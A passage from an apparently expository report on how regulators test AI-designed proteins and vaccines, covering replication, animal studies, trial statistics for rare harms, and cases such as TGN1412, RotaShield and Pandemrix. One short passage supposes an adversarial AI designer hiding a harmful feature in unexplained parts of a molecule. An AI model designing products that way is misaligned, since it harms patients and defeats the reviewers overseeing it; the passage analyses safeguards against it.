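Under the rule, designs would lose the performance that comes from those residues, and the loss could be large. According to Chan and colleagues, binding proteins designed by one recent AI system, AlphaProteo, bound their targets between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those from earlier design methods. Some of that gain would remain, since people might be able to explain some of the designs afterwards. But if an antibody binds its target 300 times more tightly, a smaller dose may be enough, and in a pandemic smaller doses would let the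 same factory supply more people.

Choosing a design that people can explain may often sacrifice little effectiveness. Tighter binding does not always help patients, particularly with a vaccine, where getting a strong immune response is usually the harder problem. SKYCovione reached approval with a scaffold designed using older, more explicable methods. *PLM-eXplain* splits a protein model's internal representation into features that people defined and a remainder that they cannot explain, and still predicts accurately in three classification tasks. This is only mildly encouraging, because the predictions can draw on the remainder too. Classifying proteins also differs from designing them, so how much effectiveness a real vaccine would lose is largely guesswork.

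Another weakness of the rule is that people are good at inventing reasons. A chemist who looks at a surface residue for long enough will probably think of a possible function for it. A stricter version would require developers to write down what each reversion should do before they make it, and to count the explanation only if the result matches the prediction.

A less strict rule seems more sensible than a ban. Developers could revert every change that brings no measurable benefit, then justify the ones that remain. For the protein with 30 unexplained changes, this means making about 30 versions, and much of the work could run alongside the animal studies. Regulators could then accept a few unexplained residues if the gain was large and no simpler design performed nearly as well. They could reasonably accept more unexplained residues in a drug for dying patients than in a vaccine for healthy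 children.

Many doctors would object that medicines have never had to be explained before they could be used. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces inflammation until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and still disagree about how it works. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox long before anyone knew what a virus was. These doctors would judge a treatment by whether patients do better in a fair trial, and would argue that a regulator that had waited for the mechanism would have denied people good medicines for no benefit.

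This reply is strong for ordinary drugs, though its examples are partly a selection of successes. Thalidomide also went on sale before anyone knew how it worked, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The reply also assumes that any flaw in a drug is an honest mistake. Doctors used lithium without knowing how it worked, but it had not been chosen for its ability to get through a trial. Any harm it caused was therefore not especially likely to occur where doctors weren't looking, so years of trials and ordinary use were a fair test.

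If the designer is adversarial, a harmful feature would most likely be in the unexplained part of the molecule, so good trial results would be much less reassuring about that part. Simplifying the design would help by giving the designer fewer residues to work with, but it could still pick a harmful design from among those that people think they can explain.

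## Laboratory replication and animal studies

Even a design that people can explain needs testing, and the first results nearly always come from the developer or from a laboratory that the developer pays. Another laboratory can repeat those experiments to check the results. Testing in animals can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for in a dish, although US regulators now want fewer animal studies.

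### Repeating the developer's experiments

In an independent replication, the second laboratory makes its own material, ideally by ordering the gene from another supplier and producing the protein from scratch. If the developer sends a vial, the experiment tests only that vial, which could differ from the intended product in a way nobody recorded. The laboratory's staff should have no stake in the result. Someone other than the designer should write the protocol, because the choice of mouse strain, dose and day of measurement can decide whether an effect appears. A third party should label the samples with codes and include a known vaccine and salt water as controls, so that nobody in the laboratory knows which mouse got what until all the measurements are in.

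Replicating laboratory and animal studies is cheap by industry standards. Repeating the Cambridge team's comparison of eight vaccine candidates would take a few months and fewer than a hundred mice. But the FDA doesn't generally require replication. It inspects laboratories and their records, which helps to catch careless or invented data but doesn't show whether anyone else would get the same result.

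The best evidence on how often laboratory findings can be replicated comes from cancer research. In 2011, scientists at the drug company Bayer reviewed 67 in-house projects, mostly on cancer, that had started from published findings. Bayer's own results matched the published ones in 20–25% of the projects. A year later, a former head of cancer research at Amgen, another drug company, reported that his teams had confirmed 6 of 53 landmark papers. Neither company released enough detail at the time for outsiders to check these figures.

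The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, was much more open. Its organisers picked 53 influential papers and planned to repeat 193 experiments in outside laboratories, with reviewers approving each protocol in advance. They completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers, and about a third of those researchers gave little or no help. The typical effect was 85% smaller in the replications. On a combined measure of success, 40% of the positive results were replicated, compared with 80% of the results that showed no effect.

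These rates may not apply to vaccines. Many of the cancer papers were exploratory, and a company about to pay for a trial has more reason to be careful. Still, a government that funds an antigen because of one laboratory's mouse data should expect the benefit to be smaller than that laboratory reported. The 80% figure is also less reassuring about safety, because a good safety result is usually a finding of no effect, and a second laboratory that uses the same insensitive test will also find no effect.

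### Official batch testing

Governments pay for routine independent tests of vaccines, but only of finished batches. In the European Union, the manufacturer sends samples and its own test results to a publicly run official medicines control laboratory. Its staff review the results, repeat the most important tests and issue a certificate that other member states accept. In Britain, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) has done this work.

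Like FDA's lot tests, these tests cover identity, purity and potency. For an mRNA vaccine, for example, analysts check that the RNA has the right sequence, that enough of it is intact and that the lipid particles contain the right amount. Potency usually means that the batch produces a set response in cells or animals, not that it protects people. The laboratory compares each batch with a specification that the manufacturer proposed and the regulator approved.

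Batch testing matters because manufacturing can go badly wrong. In 1955, some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus that the company's own tests had missed. The virus paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. An official laboratory is one of the most independent checks in the system because it has its own staff and equipment and can stop a batch, but it only checks whether the factory made the product correctly, not whether the design is sound.

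### What animal studies measure

In a toxicity study, researchers give animals repeated doses, often far above the planned human dose, and compare these animals with untreated ones. They weigh the animals, test their blood and later examine their organs under a microscope. The highest dose that causes no harm helps set the first human dose. Developers normally test a pill in a rodent and a larger species, such as dogs. They test an antibody in a species where it binds its target, often monkeys. One species is usually enough for a vaccine.

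In a challenge study, researchers vaccinate or treat animals, infect them deliberately, and measure survival, weight loss and the amount of virus in their tissues. These studies can also show whether a vaccine makes a later infection worse.

Animal studies use small groups. If a reaction affects one animal in twenty, a group of twenty has about a one-in-three chance of containing no case. High doses partly make up for this, but only when the harm increases with the dose.

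Two surveys of drug companies' records give a rough idea of how well animal tests predict human toxicity. The first, published in 2000, covered 150 drugs that had caused toxicity in people. Animal tests had shown a corresponding problem for 71% of them, and tests in rodents alone for 43%. Animal tests predicted harm to the blood, gut and heart best, and skin reactions worst.

The second survey, from 2017, followed 182 drugs from animal studies into early human trials. Of the drugs that were toxic in animals, 43% were also toxic in people, compared with 14% of those that had shown no toxicity in animals. The survey probably understates the value of animal tests, because companies never gave people the drugs that looked most dangerous in animals. Neither survey was about vaccines, whose most likely harms involve the immune system, which differs a lot between species.

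### TGN1412

Six men nearly died in 2006 because of such a difference. The German company TeGenero had developed an antibody, TGN1412, to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. It binds CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, and activates the cells even when they receive very little of the other signal they normally need. In rodents, antibodies of this type mainly caused regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system, to multiply.

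TeGenero chose monkeys for the main safety tests because the part of CD28 outside the cell is identical in monkeys and humans, according to the review *TGN1412*. The monkeys received 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and showed no ill effects. The company set the first human dose at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the highest monkey dose.

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private trial unit in London gave that dose to six healthy volunteers at about the same time, and a placebo to two others. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had severe inflammation throughout the body. In *New England journal report describes unique features of adverse reactions*, Mayor (2006) describes multiple organ failure similar to that in septic shock. *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of drug development, reports that all six were in intensive care within 16 hours and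 that all survived.

The UK regulator found the drug pure and correctly formulated, though some people had suspected contamination, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. Official batch testing would presumably have passed it. Later work disproved another theory, that CD28 differed by up to 4% between rhesus monkeys and humans.

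Testing the drug on human blood didn't reveal the danger either. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that the antibody did not trigger a release of cytokines, the signalling molecules behind the inflammation, when NIBSC scientists tested it after the trial. They were independent of the company, used human cells and knew what reaction to look for, but they still got a false negative. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes how researchers later reproduced the reaction by fixing the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it loose in liquid.

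In 2010, researchers proposed an explanation for why the monkeys stayed healthy. In humans, the drug's target, CD28, is present on effector memory T cells, which stay in tissues after an infection and release cytokines quickly when reactivated. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the monkeys' effector memory cells lack CD28. The monkeys therefore had the target on other cells, but not on the ones that made the drug dangerous in humans.

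Comparing T cells from humans and cynomolgus monkeys before the trial might have given a warning. When Waibler, Sender and colleagues made this comparison after the trial, TGN1412 set off a sustained response in the human cells but not in the monkey cells (*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, 2008).

The official inquiry made 22 recommendations, including that trial staff leave time between dosing the first volunteers, and that companies base the first dose of a risky new drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect. TeGenero had based its first dose on the largest amount that seemed harmless in monkeys. The dose was small by comparison, but enough to bind about 90% of the CD28 on the volunteers' T cells.

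Everyone involved wanted TGN1412 to be safe, and scientists knew what it bound. Researchers will often know less about an AI-generated protein with no close natural relative, so it will be harder to judge which animal is a fair substitute for a person.

### Approval on animal evidence

For some countermeasures, animal studies also provide the main evidence that the product works. Infecting volunteers with smallpox or inhaled anthrax would be unethical, and there are too few natural cases for a trial. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has allowed the agency to approve such products based on efficacy data from animals.

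The rule has four main conditions. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the germ or toxin causes harm and how the product prevents it. The product must normally work in more than one species, though one species is enough if it is a well-established model for humans. The animal studies must measure an outcome that matters to patients, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness. The developer must have enough data on how animals and people absorb and respond to the product to choose an effective human dose. The developer must still test safety in people and, if an outbreak makes it possible, study the product's benefits in patients.

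Such a study became possible for tecovirimat, an antiviral that the FDA approved for smallpox in 2018. In the animal studies, the drug had saved most of the monkeys and rabbits that researchers infected with relatives of the smallpox virus. The monkeys had received the virus that causes mpox, a milder disease. When mpox later spread among people, investigators gave tecovirimat or a placebo to about 600 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The drug did not make their lesions heal faster, and a second trial in several countries also found no benefit.

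Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox. The monkeys started treatment within days of infection, while patients often arrived later, and few patients died in either group. But the monkeys and the patients had the same virus, and survival in two animal species had not predicted the result in patients.

An AI-designed drug against a biological weapon could thus enter a national stockpile before anyone knows whether it works in people. This is less of a worry for a drug designed during a pandemic, because there would be enough patients for an ordinary trial.

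### The move away from animal tests

In 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests before human trials. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out many of the tests that developers still ran, starting with antibodies. It wants animal studies to be the exception in safety testing within three to five years. The replacements include computer models, cultured human cells and organ chips, which are small devices in which human cells imitate part of an organ.

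Much of the change was still provisional in early October 2026. Draft guidance from December 2025 would let developers of many antibodies replace a six-month monkey study with a three-month study and a broader assessment of the evidence. BioSpace's *FDA Moves to Cut Back on Testing Antibodies on Primates* notes that any animal studies must still use a species in which the antibody binds its target and has the expected effect, a standard that TGN1412's monkey studies would probably have met.

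In September 2026, FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal" with "nonclinical" throughout its regulations on drug testing. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). In July, the House passed a bill that would require similar changes. Fierce Biotech's *House passes bill directing FDA to update animal testing rules* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed a nearly identical bill but still had to approve the House version. At the end of September, the advocacy group Species Unite, in *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update* (2026), described the bill as close to passage.

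The scientific case for the change is that human cells can react in ways that animals don't. Emulate, a company that sells organ chips, reported in 2022 that its liver chip identified 87% of a set of drugs that harm human livers, most of which had looked safe in animals, and didn't flag any safe drugs as harmful. The set was small and the company has an interest in the result, but checking a chip against drugs whose effects on people are known is the right kind of test.

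FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) makes a weaker argument, that over 90% of drugs that seem safe in animals never win approval. Many of those drugs fail because they don't work, so the figure doesn't measure how well animal tests predict toxicity. Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* (2026) reports a research lobby group's reply that only 9.6% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. This is nearly the same statistic, because almost all of those drugs had already been tested in animals. The group's request for the success rate of drugs tested only with the new methods was better justified.

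FDA also presents TGN1412 as proof that human-cell tests can be better than animal tests. The right one can be, but the agency cites a paper whose title calls whole-blood tests "poorly predictive" of the reaction volunteers had to the drug. Researchers found the human-cell test that does predict the reaction only after they knew it had happened.

Alternatives to animal testing also have large gaps. FDA acknowledges that there are no validated replacements for animal tests of chronic toxicity or of harm to a developing fetus. A chip that imitates a liver won't reveal harm that depends on several organs, and a vaccine works through the lymph nodes, bone marrow and blood together. FDA still plans to extend reduced animal testing to medical countermeasures.

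Computer models make up 49% of the non-animal methods that developers submitted to FDA's drug centre over 15 years. When a computer has also designed the product, the safety model may share data or components with the design model, because many protein programs learn from the same public databases and some are built into others. Both models may then be wrong about the same molecules.

*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) reports an experiment that suggests how this could happen. The researchers gave three programs 13 pairs of viral and human proteins known to bind each other. AlphaFold 3 missed six pairs, SpatialPPIv2 missed five and AF3Complex missed four, even though many of the pairs were in their training data. AF3Complex is derived from AlphaFold 3, and all four pairs it missed were ones that AlphaFold 3 also missed. SpatialPPIv2 used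 structures that AlphaFold 3 had predicted. All three programs missed the same three pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would share fewer than one miss on average. This is weak evidence because there were only 13 pairs, and some may be hard for any program, but a reviewer who used all three programs would have had much less than three independent checks.

Tests on living human cells largely avoid this problem, because the cells react to the molecule itself, whatever the software predicted. FDA's March 2026 draft guidance on the new methods covers what decision a test supports, whether it reflects human biology, whether it is reliable and whether it suits its purpose. FDA could usefully also ask whether the test shares training data or software with the program that designed the product. If it does, regulators could decline to count its result as separate evidence until an experiment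 on cells or animals had confirmed it.

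## What a clinical trial can and cannot detect

A clinical trial measures a product's effects in people, so nobody has to judge whether a monkey or a dish of cells is a fair substitute. Trials are very good at detecting common effects that appear early, but much worse at detecting rare or late ones. Three vaccines passed their trials and then injured people in ways the trials were unlikely to detect.

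### Why a trial is hard to fool

In a typical phase 3 trial, a computer assigns each volunteer at random to the product or a placebo. If people chose for themselves, those who took a vaccine might be older or more cautious than those who refused it, and nobody could tell whether a later difference in their health came from the vaccine. Random assignment makes large groups nearly alike in age, health and habits, and also in traits that nobody measured.

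Blinding a trial means concealing who received which treatment, so that people's expectations don't affect the results. It is rarely perfect, because a volunteer with a very sore arm can often guess that they got the vaccine. Guessing can distort reports of tiredness or headaches, but it has much less effect on counts of deaths or laboratory-confirmed infections.

While the trial is running, the data safety monitoring board can see the results for each group, but the company cannot. If the company could see them, it might stop the trial when the results happened to look good. Checking too often can mislead even honest people. A statistician who tests a useless product at five points in a trial, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, has about a 14% chance of getting at least one false positive. Boards therefore usually demand stronger evidence before they stop a trial early for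 success.

Suppose a vaccine damages the liver of one person in 500 within a month, and another one in 500 would develop the same damage in that time without it. With 20,000 people in each group, there would be about 80 cases among the vaccinated and 40 in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in a thousand. This comparison works regardless of who designed the vaccine or what they intended, because the designer doesn't choose who receives it and, in a well-run trial, doesn't decide who counts as ill.

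### The arithmetic of rare harms

If a harm affects a proportion r of people, each vaccinated volunteer has a probability of 1 − r of escaping it. The probability that all n volunteers escape it is (1 − r)^n, so the probability of at least one case is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If a harm affects one person in 50,000 and a trial vaccinates 20,000 people, that probability is 33%, so about two in three such trials would have no cases.

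| True risk | Average cases among 20,000 vaccinated | Chance of at least one case | People to vaccinate for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 3 million |

We can also use the formula to find how large a risk could remain after a trial with no cases. The usual upper limit is the risk at which a trial would still have no cases 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and this result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

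For 20,000 vaccinated people, the limit is 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700. For the 39 volunteers who received pEVAC-PS, it is about one in 13. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to each subgroup separately. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 people were over 80 and none of them had a case, the risk at that age could still be as high as one in 333.

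Harms of this size do occur. *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* examines a vaccine that England offers to older people against RSV, a common lung infection. It estimates 23 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per million doses. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have little more than a one-in-three chance of including even one case caused by the vaccine.

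### Illness that would have happened anyway

A single case proves little, because most of the illnesses a vaccine might cause also occur without it. Investigators need to find more cases in the vaccinated group than chance would explain, and this can take far more volunteers than the table suggests.

A rare side effect is hardest to detect when it is an illness that is already common. Suppose a vaccine causes a heart attack in one person in 1,000 during the following year, and one volunteer in 100 would have had a heart attack anyway. In a trial with 20,000 people in each group, there would be about 220 heart attacks in the vaccinated group and 200 in the placebo group. Chance alone produces a gap of 20 or more in about one trial in three, so the investigators would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. If 100 million people then took the vaccine, it would cause 100,000 heart attacks.

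Randomisation gives both groups the same background rate of illness. Researchers who study a vaccine already in use have to estimate that rate, which can change with the season. In *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, which covers seven European countries, the syndrome first appeared to be 3.5 times as common in the six weeks after vaccination as at other times. The ratio fell to 2.0 once the researchers adjusted for the time of year.

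### Late harms and missing volunteers

Investigators can count only the cases that appear before follow-up ends. Suppose a harm affects one person in 1,000, but only one case in 20 begins within six months. In a six-month trial, only about one person in 20,000 would show the harm. If every case begins later, a six-month trial of any size will miss it. Some vaccine harms appear only when a vaccinated person later catches the virus, which may not happen during the trial.

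The comparison between the vaccine and placebo groups often ends earlier than planned. Once a vaccine has been shown to work, it is hard to justify leaving the placebo group unprotected, and once those volunteers are vaccinated, the trial no longer has a comparison group. In the COVID-19 emergency, US regulators accepted a median follow-up of two months before authorizing a vaccine.

Developers usually exclude pregnant women from the main trials, and often children and people with weak immune systems too. They have decent reasons for this, but a trial with no pregnant volunteers sets no upper limit on the risk to pregnant women or their babies. Evidence from other adults may still be relevant, but doctors who rely on it have to assume that pregnancy makes no difference.

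### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In February 1976, scientists identified a new influenza virus, similar to the 1918 pandemic virus, in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. President Ford announced in March that the government would offer a vaccine to every American. Field trials, with a planned 3,000 volunteers, began on 21 April, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978).

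The organisers divided these volunteers by age and gave them different doses from different manufacturers to find a dose that produced antibodies without too many fevers and sore arms. According to *Field Trials*, a chapter of the same book, a single dose worked poorly in children. The programme had planned to give each person one dose, so the trial had detected a common, early problem with the plan. But the vaccine also caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can paralyse the patient, in just under one person in 100,000. Even if all 3,000 volunteers had received the vaccine, there was only a 3% chance that one of them would develop the syndrome because of it.

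Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after getting their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some deaths shortly after vaccination were inevitable. Tests of the batch found no contamination, and the states soon resumed vaccination.

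The real harm emerged in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome. The doctor had just heard about a possible link on a training tape for family physicians, according to *Starting and Stopping*, another chapter. Minnesota's immunisation officer called CDC, where a physician showed no interest in a single case. Within about a week, three more cases had emerged in Minnesota and three in Alabama, and CDC began to investigate. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, 11 weeks after it began, by which time more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

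Case reports alone could not have shown whether the vaccine raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The syndrome normally affects one or two people per 100,000 a year, so 40 million people would have about 45 to 90 cases in any six weeks without a vaccine. Investigators therefore surveyed doctors in four states and compared the rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976) reports 22 cases among the vaccinated and 17 among the unvaccinated, and the rate was about seven times as high among the vaccinated. The numbers were small, and the ratio varied widely, from 1.3 in Colorado to 36 in Alabama, where only one unvaccinated person had fallen ill.

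A national search then found 1,098 patients with Guillain-Barre syndrome, 532 of whom had recently received the vaccine. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports a higher rate among vaccinated people in every adult age group, with most of the extra risk in the first five weeks after vaccination. Critics suspected that doctors had diagnosed the syndrome too readily in vaccinated patients, but later researchers checked the diagnoses in the medical records and still found an increase.

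In 2004, the Immunization Safety Review committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favours a causal link in adults, which is one step below its strongest category. The committee gave little weight to two studies of military personnel that had found no link, because soldiers are younger and healthier than the general population. It also found at most weak evidence about how the vaccine could have damaged nerves. The case for a link therefore rests on the comparison of rates and the timing, which are both fairly convincing.

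The speed of the campaign made the harm easier to find. Doctors gave tens of millions of doses in a few weeks, so the extra cases occurred close together. The committee noted that later flu vaccinations were spread over a longer period, which made any increase in a rare condition harder to detect. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) concludes that rare reactions are detected only when large numbers of people are exposed. Sencer and Millar had helped to run the programme and had an interest in defending it, but the arithmetic supports this conclusion.

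### RotaShield

RotaShield was an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The vaccine caused intussusception in a small number of the infants who received it. In this condition, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. It sometimes requires surgery and can be fatal if untreated.

The trials had given only a weak hint of the problem. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 in the comparison group. Vaccinated infants made up about two-thirds of the total, so about four of the six cases would be expected among them even if the vaccine were harmless, and five is well within the range of chance. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk.

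The reviewers nevertheless took the hint seriously. The package insert listed the condition as a possible reaction, and officials arranged to look for it in the US reporting system for suspected vaccine reactions. FDA approved RotaShield on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999 there were 15 reports of the condition, and officials suspended vaccination that month. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine on 15 October, when there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

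Fifteen reports were reason to investigate but not proof that the vaccine was responsible, because between 18 and 56 of every 100,000 American infants develop intussusception in an ordinary year. Investigators ran a national case-control study, comparing children who had the condition with similar children who didn't, to see whether more of the first group had recently been vaccinated. The risk was higher from 3 to 14 days after a dose. It peaked 3 to 7 days after the first dose, at more than 30 times the normal rate, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. Such a sharp peak is very difficult to explain by coincidence or by differences between families.

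*Rotavirus Vaccines* gives an estimated overall risk of one extra case in 4,670 to 9,474 infants, while *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives about one in 10,000. At the lower rate, the original trials probably included an infant whom the vaccine had harmed, but the investigators had no way to tell which one.

### The larger trials that followed

The developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines had to rule out a risk of the same size before approval. Merck enrolled about 68,000 infants in its main trial of RotaTeq, and GSK enrolled about 63,000 in its trial of Rotarix. In Merck's trial, staff contacted families around 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose to ask about symptoms. A safety board reviewed the cases as they occurred and could stop the trial if too many were in the vaccine group.

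Of the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq, six developed intussusception within 42 days of any dose, compared with five in the placebo group. None of the six cases followed the first dose, which had been the most dangerous one with RotaShield. By the rule of three, no cases after the first dose among 34,000 infants means a first-dose risk below about one in 11,000. The trial could barely exclude a risk of one in 10,000, and it could do so because the investigators knew which illness to look for and when.

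Both vaccines turned out to carry a smaller version of the same risk. *Childhood Intussusception* reports one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some high- and middle-income countries. At that rate, Merck's trial would have had less than one extra case on average. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports a wider range of one to six per 100,000, though studies in parts of Africa have found no increase. Doctors still use both vaccines because rotavirus is a far greater danger to infants.

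Trials this large take time. The United States had no rotavirus vaccine between 1999 and 2006, while the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poorer countries. Regulators have not always required such large trials. India licensed its own vaccine, ROTAVAC, after trials too small to assess the bowel risk, then monitored infants during a rollout in three states and found no increase in that risk.

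### Pandemrix

In autumn 2009, several European countries began vaccinating people against a new pandemic influenza with GSK's Pandemrix, which contained an oil-based adjuvant called AS03. According to *AS03- and MF59-Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccines in Children*, Europe received 31 million doses that season after only limited safety testing.

The adjuvant was not new. *World in motion* describes a trial in more than 40,000 people aged 65 or older, half of whom received a seasonal flu vaccine with AS03. GSK had also tested the adjuvant with a bird-flu antigen in about 5,000 adults, but only a few hundred children had received it in trials before the campaign.

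Children and teenagers suffered most of the harm, and some developed narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness and, in many patients, sudden muscle weakness. In Finland, the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19. The first estimate from England was lower, at roughly one case per 55,000 doses. Even a trial that vaccinated 5,000 Finnish children would have had only about a 27% chance of including at least one case caused by the vaccine.

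Sweden and Finland issued the first public warnings in August 2010, about ten months after the campaign began. Narcolepsy takes much longer to recognise than a blocked bowel. The sleepiness develops gradually, parents may put it down to adolescence, and doctors need specialised sleep tests to confirm the diagnosis. If a child in a short trial had developed narcolepsy, the trial could well have ended before anyone recognised it.

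Finnish researchers then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated young people across the country. *Antigenic Differences between AS03 Adjuvanted Influenza A (H1N1) Pandemic Vaccines* reports that the risk of narcolepsy was more than ten times as high in the vaccinated group. Researchers also found a link in Sweden, Norway, Ireland, France and the United Kingdom. Publicity may have inflated the figures, because parents of vaccinated children had more reason to seek a diagnosis, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference or similar results in so many countries.

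Scientists still disagree about how Pandemrix caused narcolepsy. Patients with the main type of the disorder have lost the brain cells that make hypocretin, a chemical that keeps people awake, and most carry a particular variant of an immune-system gene. This suggests that the immune system destroys those cells. The adjuvant seemed a likely cause, but Arepanrix, a Canadian vaccine with the same adjuvant, had a much weaker effect, if any. *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University* puts the odds of narcolepsy at 1.5 to 3 times as high after vaccination with Arepanrix as without it.

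Another theory is that a viral protein in the vaccine triggered narcolepsy. *The 2009 H1N1 pandemic, vaccine-associated narcolepsy, and the politics of risk* describes work by Vaarala and colleagues, who found more altered nucleoprotein, a protein from inside the virus, in Pandemrix than in Arepanrix. Vaccinated children with narcolepsy also had more antibodies against it than vaccinated children without the disorder. The protein may resemble part of the receptor for hypocretin, so an immune response to the protein could also damage the receptor. This would explain the difference between the vaccines, but the antibodies could be a sign of a strong immune response rather than the cause of the disease.

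Infection with the pandemic virus may also have contributed. Narcolepsy cases rose in Beijing and Taiwan after the pandemic, but researchers have not seen this elsewhere. Some have suggested that Pandemrix caused narcolepsy only in children who had already been infected. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* calls this idea "purely speculative". *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* considers the autoimmune explanation plausible but unproven.

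In 2009, vaccines with these adjuvants protected people better than those without, so governments have good reason to want them in the next pandemic. But until someone knows what went wrong, nobody can design a laboratory test to show whether a new vaccine with AS03 carries the same risk.

### Harms that no feasible trial can exclude

Trials can be much larger than companies usually run. In the randomised part of the 1954 US polio vaccine trial, about 200,000 children received the vaccine and a similar number received a placebo. If none of 200,000 vaccinated people suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate would be about one in 67,000. A government could in principle organise a trial on this scale in a pandemic, but it would need a lot of vaccine early and would have to persuade hundreds of thousands of people to risk getting a placebo.

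A trial cannot realistically rule out a harm rarer than about one in 70,000, even if it appears quickly. To have a good chance of showing that a vaccine causes an illness in one person in 50,000, investigators would need about 400,000 people in each group, even if the illness never occurred otherwise. If another one person in 50,000 would fall ill anyway, they would need more than a million in each group. Trials of tens of thousands of people were too small to reliably identify the rare cases of clotting after some COVID-19 vaccines and heart inflammation after others.

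Whether a trial detects a side effect that affects between roughly one in 5,000 and one in 70,000 people depends on what the investigators know in advance. The rotavirus trials ruled out a risk of one in 10,000 because investigators already knew from RotaShield which illness to look for. If a new type of vaccine had an unknown side effect, a trial of the same size might include several cases without anyone connecting them to the vaccine. A small increase in a common disease is even harder to detect, and trials can miss it even when it amounts to one extra case per 1,000 people.

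Recruiting more volunteers does not help a trial detect harms that begin after the comparison with the placebo group ends. To detect a harm that first appears two years after vaccination, investigators need a placebo group that stays unvaccinated for more than two years. Withholding a working vaccine for that long would be unethical in a deadly pandemic, so no acceptable trial could rule out such a harm, however common it was.

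Late harms could also affect far more people than rare ones. If 300 million people take a vaccine that paralyses one in 100,000, it will paralyse about 3,000. If the vaccine causes a serious illness in one person in 100 after two years, three million people will become ill, and most of them will have taken it before anyone notices the problem. Experience with ordinary vaccines is reassuring, because their known side effects have mostly begun within weeks, except for those that depend on a later infection.

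## Vaccines that make a later infection worse

With a few vaccines, people stayed well until they caught the germ the vaccine was meant to stop, and then became sicker than they would have been without vaccination. This is called vaccine-enhanced disease. It is rare, but hard to test for, because it appears only in volunteers who later catch the germ. Gartlan, Tipton and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Disease and Pathogenic Human Coronaviruses*, point out that people can also confuse it with a vaccine that simply failed to work.

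### How immunity can backfire

A vaccine usually makes a later infection worse only when two things go wrong together. *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Respiratory Disease* (Dillard, Saldivar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vaccine fails to stop the infection or control it quickly, and the immune memory it left behind then does more damage than a first encounter with the germ would. If only the first happens, the person has an ordinary infection.

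When a vaccine makes a later infection worse, the problem often starts with antibodies that attach to the virus without neutralising it. RSV, for example, enters cells using a fusion protein that changes shape as it works. Most of the antibodies that block the virus well can attach only to the protein's shape before fusion. If a vaccine contains the later shape, people make plenty of antibodies, but few of them block the virus. Antibodies can also fail to neutralise a virus because they bind too loosely. The immune system normally spends weeks selecting cells whose antibodies bind more tightly, and some killed vaccines don't stimulate it enough to do this.

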